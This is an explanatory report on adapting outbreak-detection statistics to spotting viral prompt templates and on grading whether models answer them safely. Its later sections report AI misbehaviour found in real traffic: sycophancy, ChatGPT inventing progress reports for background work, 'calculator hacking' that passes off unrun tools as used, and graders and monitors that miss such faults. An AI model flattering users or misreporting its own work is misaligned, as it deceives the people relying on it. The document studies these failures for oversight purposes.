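A cumulative sum carries small excesses over from one day to the next. Each day the program updates a running total, S:

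S today = max(0, S yesterday + (count − mean) ÷ standard deviation − k)

The constant k is usually ½. On an ordinary day the program subtracts more than it adds, so the total stays near zero. If the counts stay high, the total grows until it passes a threshold and the program raises an alarm.

The first week of the example, used as the baseline, has a mean of 41 users a day and a standard deviation of 2.9. If 44 people then use the template every day, the daily count is only about one standard deviation above the mean, so a rule that requires three would never raise an alarm. The cumulative sum, however, grows by about 0.52 a day and passes a threshold of 4 on the eighth day.

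Fricker and colleagues compared this approach with the EARS methods after setting each to raise a false alarm once every 100 days on average. For the cumulative sum, they predicted each day's count with a regression on recent days and added up the prediction errors. For medium-sized simulated outbreaks, C1 and C2 caught only about 25 to 35 percent. The cumulative sum with a 56-day baseline caught nearly 80 percent of the longest outbreaks. This comparison is fairer than the one by Hutwagner and colleagues, in which the methods had different false alarm rates. Fricker and colleagues recommended replacing C1, C2 and C3 with cumulative sums.

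However, the program also adds up small changes unrelated to an outbreak. Unkel and colleagues warn that a slight improvement in how hospitals report cases can set off an alarm unless the agency resets the baseline often. Growth in a provider's total number of users would have the same effect. The rise from 41 to 44 in the example is only 7 percent, and a fast-growing service might grow that much in a month without any template becoming more popular.

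### Scan statistics

A template may first spread in one country or one language, where a few dozen extra users hardly affect the worldwide count. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to search for outbreaks across many places and periods at once, using only the number of cases in each area on each day.

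The program first works out how many cases to expect in an area on a given day. It multiplies the area's share of all cases over the whole period by the total number of cases that day. If Brazil accounts for a tenth of a template's users over the month and 600 people use the template today, the expected number in Brazil is 60.

It then tries every circle of neighbouring areas, up to a maximum size, together with every run of days that ends today. If a combination contains c cases, when the program expected μ, out of C cases in all, its score is

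(c ÷ μ)^c × ((C − c) ÷ (C − μ))^(C − c)

A high score means the combination has many more cases than expected. The program keeps the highest-scoring combination and estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a score at least that high. It shuffles the dates among the cases 999 times and repeats the whole search each time. If only four of the shuffled sets score higher than the real data, the real data rank fifth out of 1,000, which gives a probability of 0.005. Because every shuffled set goes through the same search, this probability accounts for the huge number of combinations.

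Kulldorff and colleagues replayed a year of records of emergency visits for diarrhoea in New York City through a program that detects unusual clusters. Of the four most unusual clusters, three came shortly before citywide outbreaks. One of them, on 9 February 2002, had 63 cases over two days, compared with an expected 34.7, and visits across the city rose sharply from the next day.

The method can't detect a rise that starts everywhere at once, because the expected numbers rise along with the daily total. A template from a popular TikTok video could easily spread that way. The method is also very sensitive to missing data. When the researchers first tried it, incomplete records from some hospitals caused several false alarms.

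A provider could also define neighbours by similar embeddings instead of geography, and search groups of neighbouring prompt clusters. This might recover a template that tight grouping had split into many small clusters. The New York study tested the method only on hospital visits, so it is not evidence that this would work.

### Bursts in streams of text

Some researchers have applied the health formulas directly to text. For example, *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* tested C2 and C3 on the daily number of online news reports about a disease in a particular country. In *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, Kleinberg (2002) looked instead at the time between messages. Kleinberg wanted to organise a large archive of personal email, in which messages on a topic tend to arrive in bursts.

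Messages arrive irregularly even when nothing unusual is happening, so a simple rule based on short gaps would produce many false bursts and split long real ones. Kleinberg models the messages as coming from a source that switches between a normal state and one or more faster states. In each state, the gaps between messages follow an exponential distribution, with density αe^(−αx) for a gap of length x, where α is the average number of messages per unit of time. In the normal state, α is the average rate for the whole stream. Each faster state has a rate that is a fixed multiple, such as 2, of the rate in the state below it.

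The program finds the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty. Each gap adds −ln(αe^(−αx)), which is small when the gap fits the current state. Each step up to a faster state adds γ ln n, where n is the number of gaps and γ is a setting, usually 1. Stepping down adds nothing. The program therefore reports a burst only if the faster state fits the gaps well enough to outweigh the penalty for entering it.

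For a stream of about 1,000 messages that normally arrive at 40 a day, entering the faster state carries a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If messages start arriving at 80 a day, each one offsets about 0.19 of that penalty on average, so the program needs about 36 messages, less than half a day's worth, to detect the rise. If they arrive at only 60 a day, as at the end of the earlier example, each offsets just 0.026, and the rise would have to last more than four days. With a factor smaller than 2, the program would detect this rise sooner.

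Kleinberg's method is good at marking when a burst began and ended, and it can find short, intense bursts inside longer ones. But it analyses a stream that has already arrived, so a provider would have to keep rerunning it to use it for warnings, and a new message could change the estimated start of a burst. The average rate also includes the burst itself, which makes a large burst look less unusual, much as recent days do in C1.

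### How prompts differ from diseases

A new template has no baseline. If nobody used it last week, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the C2 formula would divide by zero. Tokars and colleagues point out that a minimum standard deviation of 0.2 would prevent this, but a single case would then score 5 and raise an alarm. The Arena study found that most prompts are new on any given day, so a provider using this rule would get alarms for most prompts.

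For new templates, a fixed threshold is probably more practical. For example, the provider might review any new cluster that 200 accounts use within a day. It could set the threshold using its records of how quickly new clusters usually grow, and the number of clusters its staff have time to review. The threshold could be much lower for long prompts, which rarely match by coincidence. Once a template has a few weeks of history, the provider can switch to one of the other methods.

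Total traffic also changes. Tokars and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying today's total visits by the share of baseline visits that were for a given syndrome (a group of related symptoms). In the example, 287 people used the template during the first seven days. If the service's daily user counts added up to 70 million over those days and it has 11 million users today, the expected count is 11 million × 287 ÷ 70 million, or about 45, instead of the unadjusted 41.

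The adjustment can mislead if something unrelated changes the total. Kulldorff and colleagues give the example of a pharmacy, where a sales promotion could hide a real rise in purchases of diarrhoea medicine. Similarly, a new free plan or a popular image feature might increase a chatbot's total so much that a dangerous template's share falls even as more people use it.

In the military clinics' data, each weekday had 16 to 21 percent of the week's visits and each weekend day only 3 or 4 percent, so a seven-day baseline would make many ordinary Mondays look high. Keeping separate baselines for weekdays and weekends helped there, but it slightly reduced detection in hospital emergency departments, which are about as busy at weekends as on weekdays. A provider might therefore need separate baselines for work templates but not for jokes. Homework prompts probably follow a similar pattern over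 the year, rising when term starts and falling in the holidays. Comparing with the same weeks of last year, as Farrington's method does, would help if the provider has records that old. The provider would also need to know when new models came out, since releases can set off surges such as the one in strawberry questions.

A sick person usually visits an emergency room once, but one person can send a prompt thousands of times. If the usual 41 people use a template and a developer's script sends another 5,000 copies, the number of messages rises more than a hundredfold while the number of accounts rises by one. This is a reason to count accounts, as are the repeated prompts in Arena's data. Where the provider can recognise linked accounts, it should count them as one. The number of messages is still worth recording, because a large number per account is a sign of automation.

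### False alarms across many clusters

A provider would have to watch many clusters. Under a normal distribution, a count has a 0.00135 probability of being more than three standard deviations above the mean. If a provider tests 100,000 clusters against this threshold every day, it will get about 135 false alarms a day when nothing unusual is happening in any of them. If it tested them every hour, it would get about 3,240 a day.

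Even these figures are too low, because they assume that the provider knows the true mean and standard deviation. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate that with a seven-day baseline, the chance of a false alarm at three standard deviations is 1.55 percent, more than ten times the earlier figure. If a cluster had only one or two users on each day of the baseline, the chance rises to 9.53 percent. In Hutwagner and colleagues' simulations, C2 raised an alarm on 2.8 percent of days in artificial data without any outbreaks.

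| Quiet clusters | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms a day in 100,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, mean and standard deviation known | 0.135% | 135 |
| Normal distribution, both estimated from seven days | 1.55% | 1,550 |
| Simulated health data, C2 | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| One or two users a day in the baseline | 9.53% | 9,530 |

A higher threshold would reduce the number of false alarms but also delay the real ones or miss them altogether. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each cluster, the provider calculates a p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if nothing unusual is happening. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with

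(its position in the list ÷ number of clusters) × the share of false alarms it will accept

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure lists the clusters' p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit that rises with its position. It finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and flags that cluster and every cluster before it. With 100,000 clusters and an accepted false-alarm share of 10 percent, the limit is 0.000001 for the first cluster and 0.00005 for the fiftieth. If the fiftieth is the last to pass, the provider reviews 50 clusters and can expect about five to be false alarms. The limit for flagging a cluster is less strict when many clusters are rising and stricter when few are.

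The procedure only works if the p-values are accurate. On a seven-day baseline, the C2 score of 6.5 from the example has a p-value of about 0.0005, after allowing for uncertainty in the mean and standard deviation. Chance alone would produce about 50 scores that high every day among 100,000 clusters, so the procedure would probably not flag the template until its use had grown further. A longer baseline would give a smaller p-value for the same score. The procedure's guarantee also assumes that the test scores are independent or tend to rise together, which is plausible for neighbouring clusters but not certain. The guarantee covers only false alarms caused by chance, so the procedure would still flag a real surge in a harmless joke.

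Health agencies have experience with this problem, though on a smaller scale. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, describe a database that covers 3,303 types of pathogen, some about a million times as common as others. The agency's program ranks the diseases it flags by an exceedance score, which *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* defines as

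(count − expected count) ÷ (U − expected count)

A score of 1 or more means the count has reached the limit. With the Farrington limit of 59.8, the template in the example scores 1.01, so it would be near the bottom of the list. Staff who have time for only 20 cases could start at the top, although a high score shows only that the rise is unusual, not that it is harmful.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known attempt to detect outbreaks from what people type. According to *Social media*, a review of such tools, Google tracked 50 million common search queries and chose the 45 that best matched the CDC's figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness. It then used those queries to estimate the current number of visits, one to two weeks before the CDC released its own figures. Early reports put the estimates' accuracy at 97 percent.

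Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic in the United States. In September 2009, Google updated the model with data from the start of the pandemic, and the updated version did better on the second wave (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). In the winter of 2012–13, it greatly overestimated flu-like illness and put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

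Critics blamed the overestimates partly on news coverage that led healthy people to search for flu, and partly on searches by people who had other illnesses with similar symptoms. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, argue more fundamentally that even a perfect estimate of flu-like illness need not match the number of people who actually have influenza. After the bad winter, many people saw the project as an example of the arrogance of big data, but *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls that reputation "probably misplaced" and re-examines the estimates with newer surveillance data.

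Estimates that arrive a week early can be useful even if they need correcting, but this system went wrong during a new pandemic and an unusual winter, when people most needed it. Google had chosen the 45 searches because they fitted past data, and how people search can change.

A prompt monitor has an advantage here because it directly counts the people who send a template, rather than estimating their number from other data. News coverage could still inflate the count. After an article about the fake goodbye, many people might paste the message into ChatGPT out of curiosity, and a loose text pattern would count them as taking part. The bigger risk is treating the number of users as a measure of harm. A template can become ten times as popular without producing a single bad answer, just as searches for flu can rise without more people catching it.

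### How to judge a prompt monitor

A provider could judge a prompt monitor by its sensitivity, timeliness and positive predictive value, which are among the CDC's criteria for evaluating surveillance systems.

Sensitivity would be the share of harmful trends that set off an alarm, counting a trend as harmful if its template makes the model misbehave. This is hard to measure because the provider has no list of the trends it missed. It could adapt the method of Tokars and colleagues by adding artificial copies of a template to old records and checking how often the monitor raises an alarm. The result would depend on how realistically the copies spread. In Hutwagner and colleagues' simulations, the methods were worst at detecting one-day outbreaks, and some viral prompts may last little longer than that.

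Timeliness is best measured by lead time, the time between the alarm and when the provider would otherwise have noticed the harm. An alarm on Thursday is of little use if journalists were already writing about the template on Wednesday. Privacy rules that hide small groups can delay the alarm. Average detection times can also make a poor method look better than it is, because they usually leave out the outbreaks it missed. In Fricker and colleagues' simulations, C1 and C2 were sometimes a day or two faster than cumulative sums with long baselines, but they detected far fewer outbreaks.

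Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real problems. A monitor that counted perfectly could still do badly on this measure, since most templates that spread quickly may be harmless. The provider has to look at the model's answers to raise the share.

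## Judging whether a trend exposes unsafe behaviour

A template's popularity doesn't show how well the model answers it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for example because Claude agreed with a delusion. Software development was the most popular subject, at about 40 percent of use, and one of the safest, with fewer than 1 percent of its conversations carrying a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A provider that reviewed the most popular subject first would have started there, although the figure for relationships and lifestyle, a smaller subject, was about 8 percent.

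The most common severe problem, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or make up information, appeared in only 0.076 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

To judge a particular trend, a provider can sample conversations that use the template and grade the answers against its own standards. It can then compare the failure rate with the rate for similar requests, and rerun the template on its current models. It can also estimate the harm based on how often the template is used, how often the model fails and how serious the failures are. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from ordinary traffic, not from viral prompts.

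### Sampling the answers

The provider should sample conversations at random and limit how many come from one account, because a single script could otherwise supply most of them. Recording each conversation's language and model version also helps, since a fault may appear in only one language or version.

Suppose the provider grades 300 answers to a template and finds no failures. A template that fails 1 percent of the time would still pass this test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the provider can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent. If people have used the template two million times, that rate would mean 20,000 bad answers.

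As a rule of thumb, finding no failures in a sample of n answers rules out failure rates above about 3 ÷ n. The provider would need 3,000 answers with no failures to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, and a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 2,000 failures in two million uses. These limits assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half, the limits double.

Williams and colleagues made a similar calculation when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 answers. A kind with a true rate of 2.9 per 100,000 answers would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit could easily miss a much rarer one.

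A provider can find more failures for the same effort by grading suspicious conversations more often. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. The provider then has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of all conversations. Suppose a classifier marks 5 percent of a template's conversations as suspicious, and the provider grades 300 of these and 300 of the others. It finds 60 failures among the suspicious conversations it graded and none among the others. The suspicious group's failure rate is 20 percent, which adds 1 percentage point to the overall rate because the group makes up 5 percent of the conversations.

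The provider now has 60 bad answers to study, while a random sample of 600 would have contained about six. But the other 95 percent of conversations could still have a failure rate of up to 1 percent. Searching where failures are likely is a good way to find examples but does little to show that the remaining conversations are safe.

### Grading the answers

Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow and intrudes on users' privacy, so providers use automated graders for most of this work. A grader needs a precise question. For the fake goodbye, the question might be whether the reply presses the user to stay or return, and the grader would also be given examples of warm farewells that do neither.

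The grader also needs enough context. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), standard templates for AI graders have no place for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the policy the model was meant to follow, or the tools it used. Calculator hacking would be hard for a grader to recognise without a record of the tools, because the answer reads as if the model had run a search. For the fake goodbye, the grader should also see whether the user chose a friendly style.

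Sharma and colleagues graded conversations in two stages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed those that were clearly irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of problem. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because a grader could rate every mild case as moderate and still pass. Haiku also removed about 10 percent of the conversations it should have kept, so Opus never rated them.

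In a later experiment, the grader sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference. At other times it labelled answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". If a provider relied on a grader like this, a new model could appear safer just because it used such phrases more often.

### Comparing with similar requests and rerunning the template

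A failure rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose the grader finds that 30 of 1,000 replies to the fake goodbye press the user to stay, compared with 10 of 1,000 replies to people who say goodbye in other ways. The difference of 2 percentage points has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups had a rate of 3 percent, the template would not be the cause, but the provider would have found a wider problem with how its model handles goodbyes.

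The people who use a template may differ from those who don't. For example, fake goodbyes may come mostly from people with long, personal chat histories, to whom the model may write more emotional replies whatever they ask. To test this, the provider can take the earlier part of some real conversations and generate two replies for each, one to the template and one to an ordinary goodbye. Since both replies follow the same history, any difference between them must come from the message.

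Rerunning the prompts also shows whether the problem still exists, because some of the sampled answers may come from a model the provider has since replaced. The provider should generate several answers to each prompt, since the same prompt can draw a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) builds on this idea by estimating how likely each prompt in a small test set is to draw a bad answer, then using those estimates to forecast failures across far more prompts.

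Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well reruns match real use. They had new models answer old ChatGPT conversations, and their predicted failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, when the measured rate was 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between their test setup and the live service. A rerun that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety for templates that make the model search the web or use other tools. It would also be weak evidence for the fake goodbye unless the test included the user's earlier chats.

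### Estimating the harm

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. If two million people send a joke template and 0.1 percent of the answers are bad, there are 2,000 bad answers. If 20,000 people send a question about combining medicines and 5 percent of the answers are bad, there are 1,000 bad answers, but these could put someone in hospital.

Ranking trends by the number of failures multiplied by a severity score assumes that, on a scale from 0 to 7, one failure with a score of 6 is as bad as six failures with a score of 1, which may not be true. Reporting the number of failures at each level of severity avoids that assumption. Some failures may also do no harm, because a script sent the prompt and nobody reads the answer.

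### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 templates are rising in use and 1 percent of them are unsafe. The provider's grader catches 90 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trends | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe trends | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 9 of about 59 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15 percent. The grader is fairly accurate, but safe trends outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1, so even with a small false alarm rate, most of the flags are false. Cutting that rate to 1 percent would raise the positive predictive value to nearly 48 percent.

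A real test in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) shows the same effect. A grader looked for breaches of confidentiality in 855 pairs of answers from AI agents with memory. It caught 61 of the 62 breaches but also raised 95 false alarms, so only 39 percent of its flags were right. Breaches made up about 7 percent of the test set. At 1 percent, with the same error rates, only about 8 percent of the flags would have been right.

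False alarms also distort the failure rate within a single trend. A grader that wrongly flags 5 percent of good answers will flag about 15 in a sample of 300 even if all of them are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 8 percent of answers, the corrected rate of bad answers is 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5 percent.

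The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 1.2 percent if the specificity were 93 percent, and 5.7 percent if it were 97 percent. The provider therefore needs a set of answers that people have labelled carefully, preferably from the same trend. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied this kind of correction to AI labels on 2,977 UK police logs. The model had flagged signs of vulnerability too often, so the correction lowered every estimate. The margins of error stayed wide, partly because people had checked only a small sample.

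The correction fails when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that monitored AI agents handling real transactions and caught about a fifth of their defects. If such a grader flags 10 percent of conversations and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is about 50 percent. If it flags none, the true rate could be zero or quite high, and only human checks can show which.

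### Comparing two automated checks

In 2024, Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so clusters with higher average scores generally had a larger share of flagged conversations, but the two measures differed for some clusters.

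The classifiers flagged too little in some clusters with high concern scores. They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31 percent in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Other clusters had low concern scores but many flags. The classifiers flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. They also flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons and some harmless programming questions about security.

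A provider could use this method to decide which trends need a closer look. For example, a viral Dungeons & Dragons template might look dangerous if the provider only counted classifier flags. But the researchers treated the concern scores as correct, so comparing the flags with those scores can't reveal a fault that both miss. A missed flag also doesn't show that Claude gave a harmful answer, because Claude may have refused. The percentages describe classifiers and a model from 2024, and are weak evidence of how well Anthropic's current ones work.

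### Using users' reactions to find faults

OpenAI has tried to find misbehaviour by starting from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow this use of their data, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and support their diagnosis with quotes. AI models also cluster the diagnoses to find common themes. The models that make the diagnoses work without a list of faults to look for, so they can find ones that OpenAI did not expect.

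Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published standards for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't report the two underlying rates, but if 1 percent of other conversations contained a violation, only about 2 percent of those with a worsening mood would. A worsening mood is therefore a useful reason to read a conversation, but poor evidence of misbehaviour by itself.

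Some of the faults would have been hard to see in a single answer. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows, although the user's ambiguous request might have meant only certain cells. The mistake became clear when the user ran the macro and lost data. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer instead of doing the next step. Williams and colleagues' graders label only the last answer in a conversation, so they might well have missed that repetition.

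The method also picked up known differences between models. The graders found GPT-5 less conversational than GPT-4o but less likely to say untrue things, and found that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched users' public comments and OpenAI's release notes. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the graders detect real differences, though it doesn't show how many unknown faults they miss.

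Sheahan then tested graders on a separate set of ChatGPT conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke faults. The graders scored the severity of each fault from 0 to 7. GPT-5 matched human experts' severity labels better than o3, an older OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the still older o1. GPT-5 also had the highest F1 score. Letting a grader think for longer also helped, but less than using a stronger model.

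The test set contained more misbehaviour than real traffic does, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in practice. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had written the answers, so GPT-5 was grading some of its own. The study didn't group conversations by template, so it provides evidence about finding and diagnosing bad answers, but not about detecting prompt trends. A provider could adapt the method to detect trends by checking whether users' moods worsen more often after one template than after similar requests.

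### Pleased users

Looking for unhappy users misses bad answers that people like. Users often like sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter them or agree with them when it shouldn't. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs also gave more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were lower when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted.

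In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Someone who posts a touching reply to a fake goodbye is probably pleased with it too, so a search for worsening moods would miss that conversation.

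A provider can test for sycophancy without relying on users' opinions by asking questions with known answers and then pushing back. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested one model this way under different instructions. Under pressure, the model gave accurate answers 59.6 percent of the time with no special instructions, 81.9 percent when told to put accuracy first, and 8.7 percent when told to be strongly sycophantic. If a template asks the model to confirm a belief, the provider could rerun it with claims known to be false.

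Graders are also poor at spotting sycophancy. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 AI models as graders on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour and half acceptable answers to the same requests. The share of misbehaviour they missed ranged from under 10 percent to about 70 percent, and those that missed less usually raised more false alarms. The graders were best at catching open safety violations. They tended to miss sycophancy, and raised few false alarms about it.

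Yang and colleagues also asked the graders to quote evidence for each flag. This helped them catch safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It did little for sycophancy, which often has no single sentence to quote. Most of the models tested were cheap or small, so the strongest current ones may do better. The test still shows that a provider should measure a grader's accuracy separately for each kind of fault.

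### Jokes that look like distress

A grader may be unable to tell joking goodbyes from sincere ones. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the models that summarise conversations for Clio can miss sarcasm and slang. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users worried that ChatGPT couldn't distinguish sarcasm from a real crisis. These worries don't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake, but a grader reading the same text faces the same difficulty.

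In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly desperate messages asking another person for money. The grader misread the distress in those messages as the user being upset with the conversation. It then detected that the messages looked like a romance scam, and that ChatGPT had warned against asking for money before helping. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". A harmless template for writing sad song lyrics could cause the same misreading.

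Later messages sometimes make the user's meaning clear, but many people who join a trend take a screenshot and leave. When the grader can't tell whether a user is joking, it can grade the reply as if the user were serious. That standard would allow a warm farewell but not a reply that made the user feel guilty for leaving. The provider can then judge the reply without guessing how many senders were in distress, though it would still need that number to estimate the harm.

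### How far a provider can trust its graders

Recent tests show that graders often agree with people. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety judgments on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7 percent). In *Chain of Risk* (2026), graders and people gave a model's reasoning the same score on a 1-to-5 scale 84.7 percent of the time, while pairs of people agreed 80.9 percent of the time. That comparison used only 80 examples, but it suggests that some disagreement comes from unclear standards rather than the grader.

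When failures are rare, a grader's high agreement with people is weaker evidence that it can detect them. If 1 percent of answers are bad, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 99 percent of the time. Accuracy also depends on the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that graders agreed strongly with people on narrow questions about coding agents, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to tell from a long log whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), graders are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. So if a grader finds no unsafe answers to a viral investment prompt, that is weaker evidence of safety than the same result for a prompt about fighting.

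Adding a second grader helps less than one might expect because graders tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose a second grader with the same accuracy checks all 59 flags. If the two graders' mistakes were independent, about 77 percent of the flags the second grader confirmed would be correct, up from 15 percent with one grader. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. With the same correlation in the example, only about 23 percent of the confirmed flags would be correct.

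Hossain and colleagues estimate a panel's equivalent number of independent graders as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three graders, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

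On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three leading models were right 71 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time. A panel of six leading models and five small open-weight ones reached 71.3 percent. Some of the errors may come from debatable labels in the dataset. Still, using graders from different companies gives little protection against shared errors, because their errors were about as closely related as those of graders from the same company.

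People therefore need to read some of the answers themselves, including a random sample of those that every grader passed. If they check only the flagged answers, they will learn how many flags are wrong but not how many failures the graders missed.

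## Separating a change in users from a change in the model

Suppose a provider's graders find more bad answers this month than last. Users may be asking for different things, for example because a prompt template that the model has always handled badly is spreading. Or the model may be answering the same requests worse, perhaps because the provider released a new version. The provider needs to know which, because going back to the old version helps only if the new version caused the rise. If the old version fails on the template too, the provider has to fix that weakness or block the template.

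The overall rate of bad answers can't settle the question. Suppose a template makes up 1 percent of traffic and draws 200 bad answers per 100,000, while all other traffic draws 1 per 100,000. The overall rate per 100,000 is

0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 3

If the template's share of traffic grows to 5 percent, the overall rate rises to about 11 per 100,000, although the model hasn't changed. The rate also rises to about 11 if the template stays at 1 percent and a new model fails on it 1,000 times per 100,000.

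### Holding the mix of requests fixed

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they compare death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its people are healthier at every age. Standardisation removes this effect by applying each country's death rate at each age to the same imaginary population. A provider can do the same with requests. It divides them into groups, measures the failure rate in each group, and adds up

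(the group's share of a fixed mix of requests) × (the model's failure rate in that group)

Suppose the template grows from 1 to 5 percent of traffic while a new model cuts its failure rate from 200 to 100 per 100,000. The table gives the overall rate for each combination of model and mix.

| Bad answers per 100,000 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Template is 1% of traffic | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Template is 5% of traffic | 11.0 | 6.0 |

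In its live traffic, the provider sees only the rise from 3.0 to 6.0, which makes the new model look twice as bad. With the mix held at 1 percent, the rate falls from 3.0 to 2.0, and at 5 percent it falls from 11.0 to 6.0. The new model is better at either mix, so the spread of the template caused the whole rise. The size of the improvement depends on the mix, so the provider should report which one it used.

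Standardisation only works if the mix of prompts within each group stays the same. If people add a clause to a template and the new wording fails more often, the template's failure rate will rise and the model will seem to have got worse. The provider would have to put the new wording in its own group. A new model can also change what people ask. For example, standardisation would correctly count the surge in strawberry questions as a change in requests, but OpenAI's update to GPT-4o probably triggered the surge.

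### The goblin investigation

OpenAI faced this problem when its models began to mention goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

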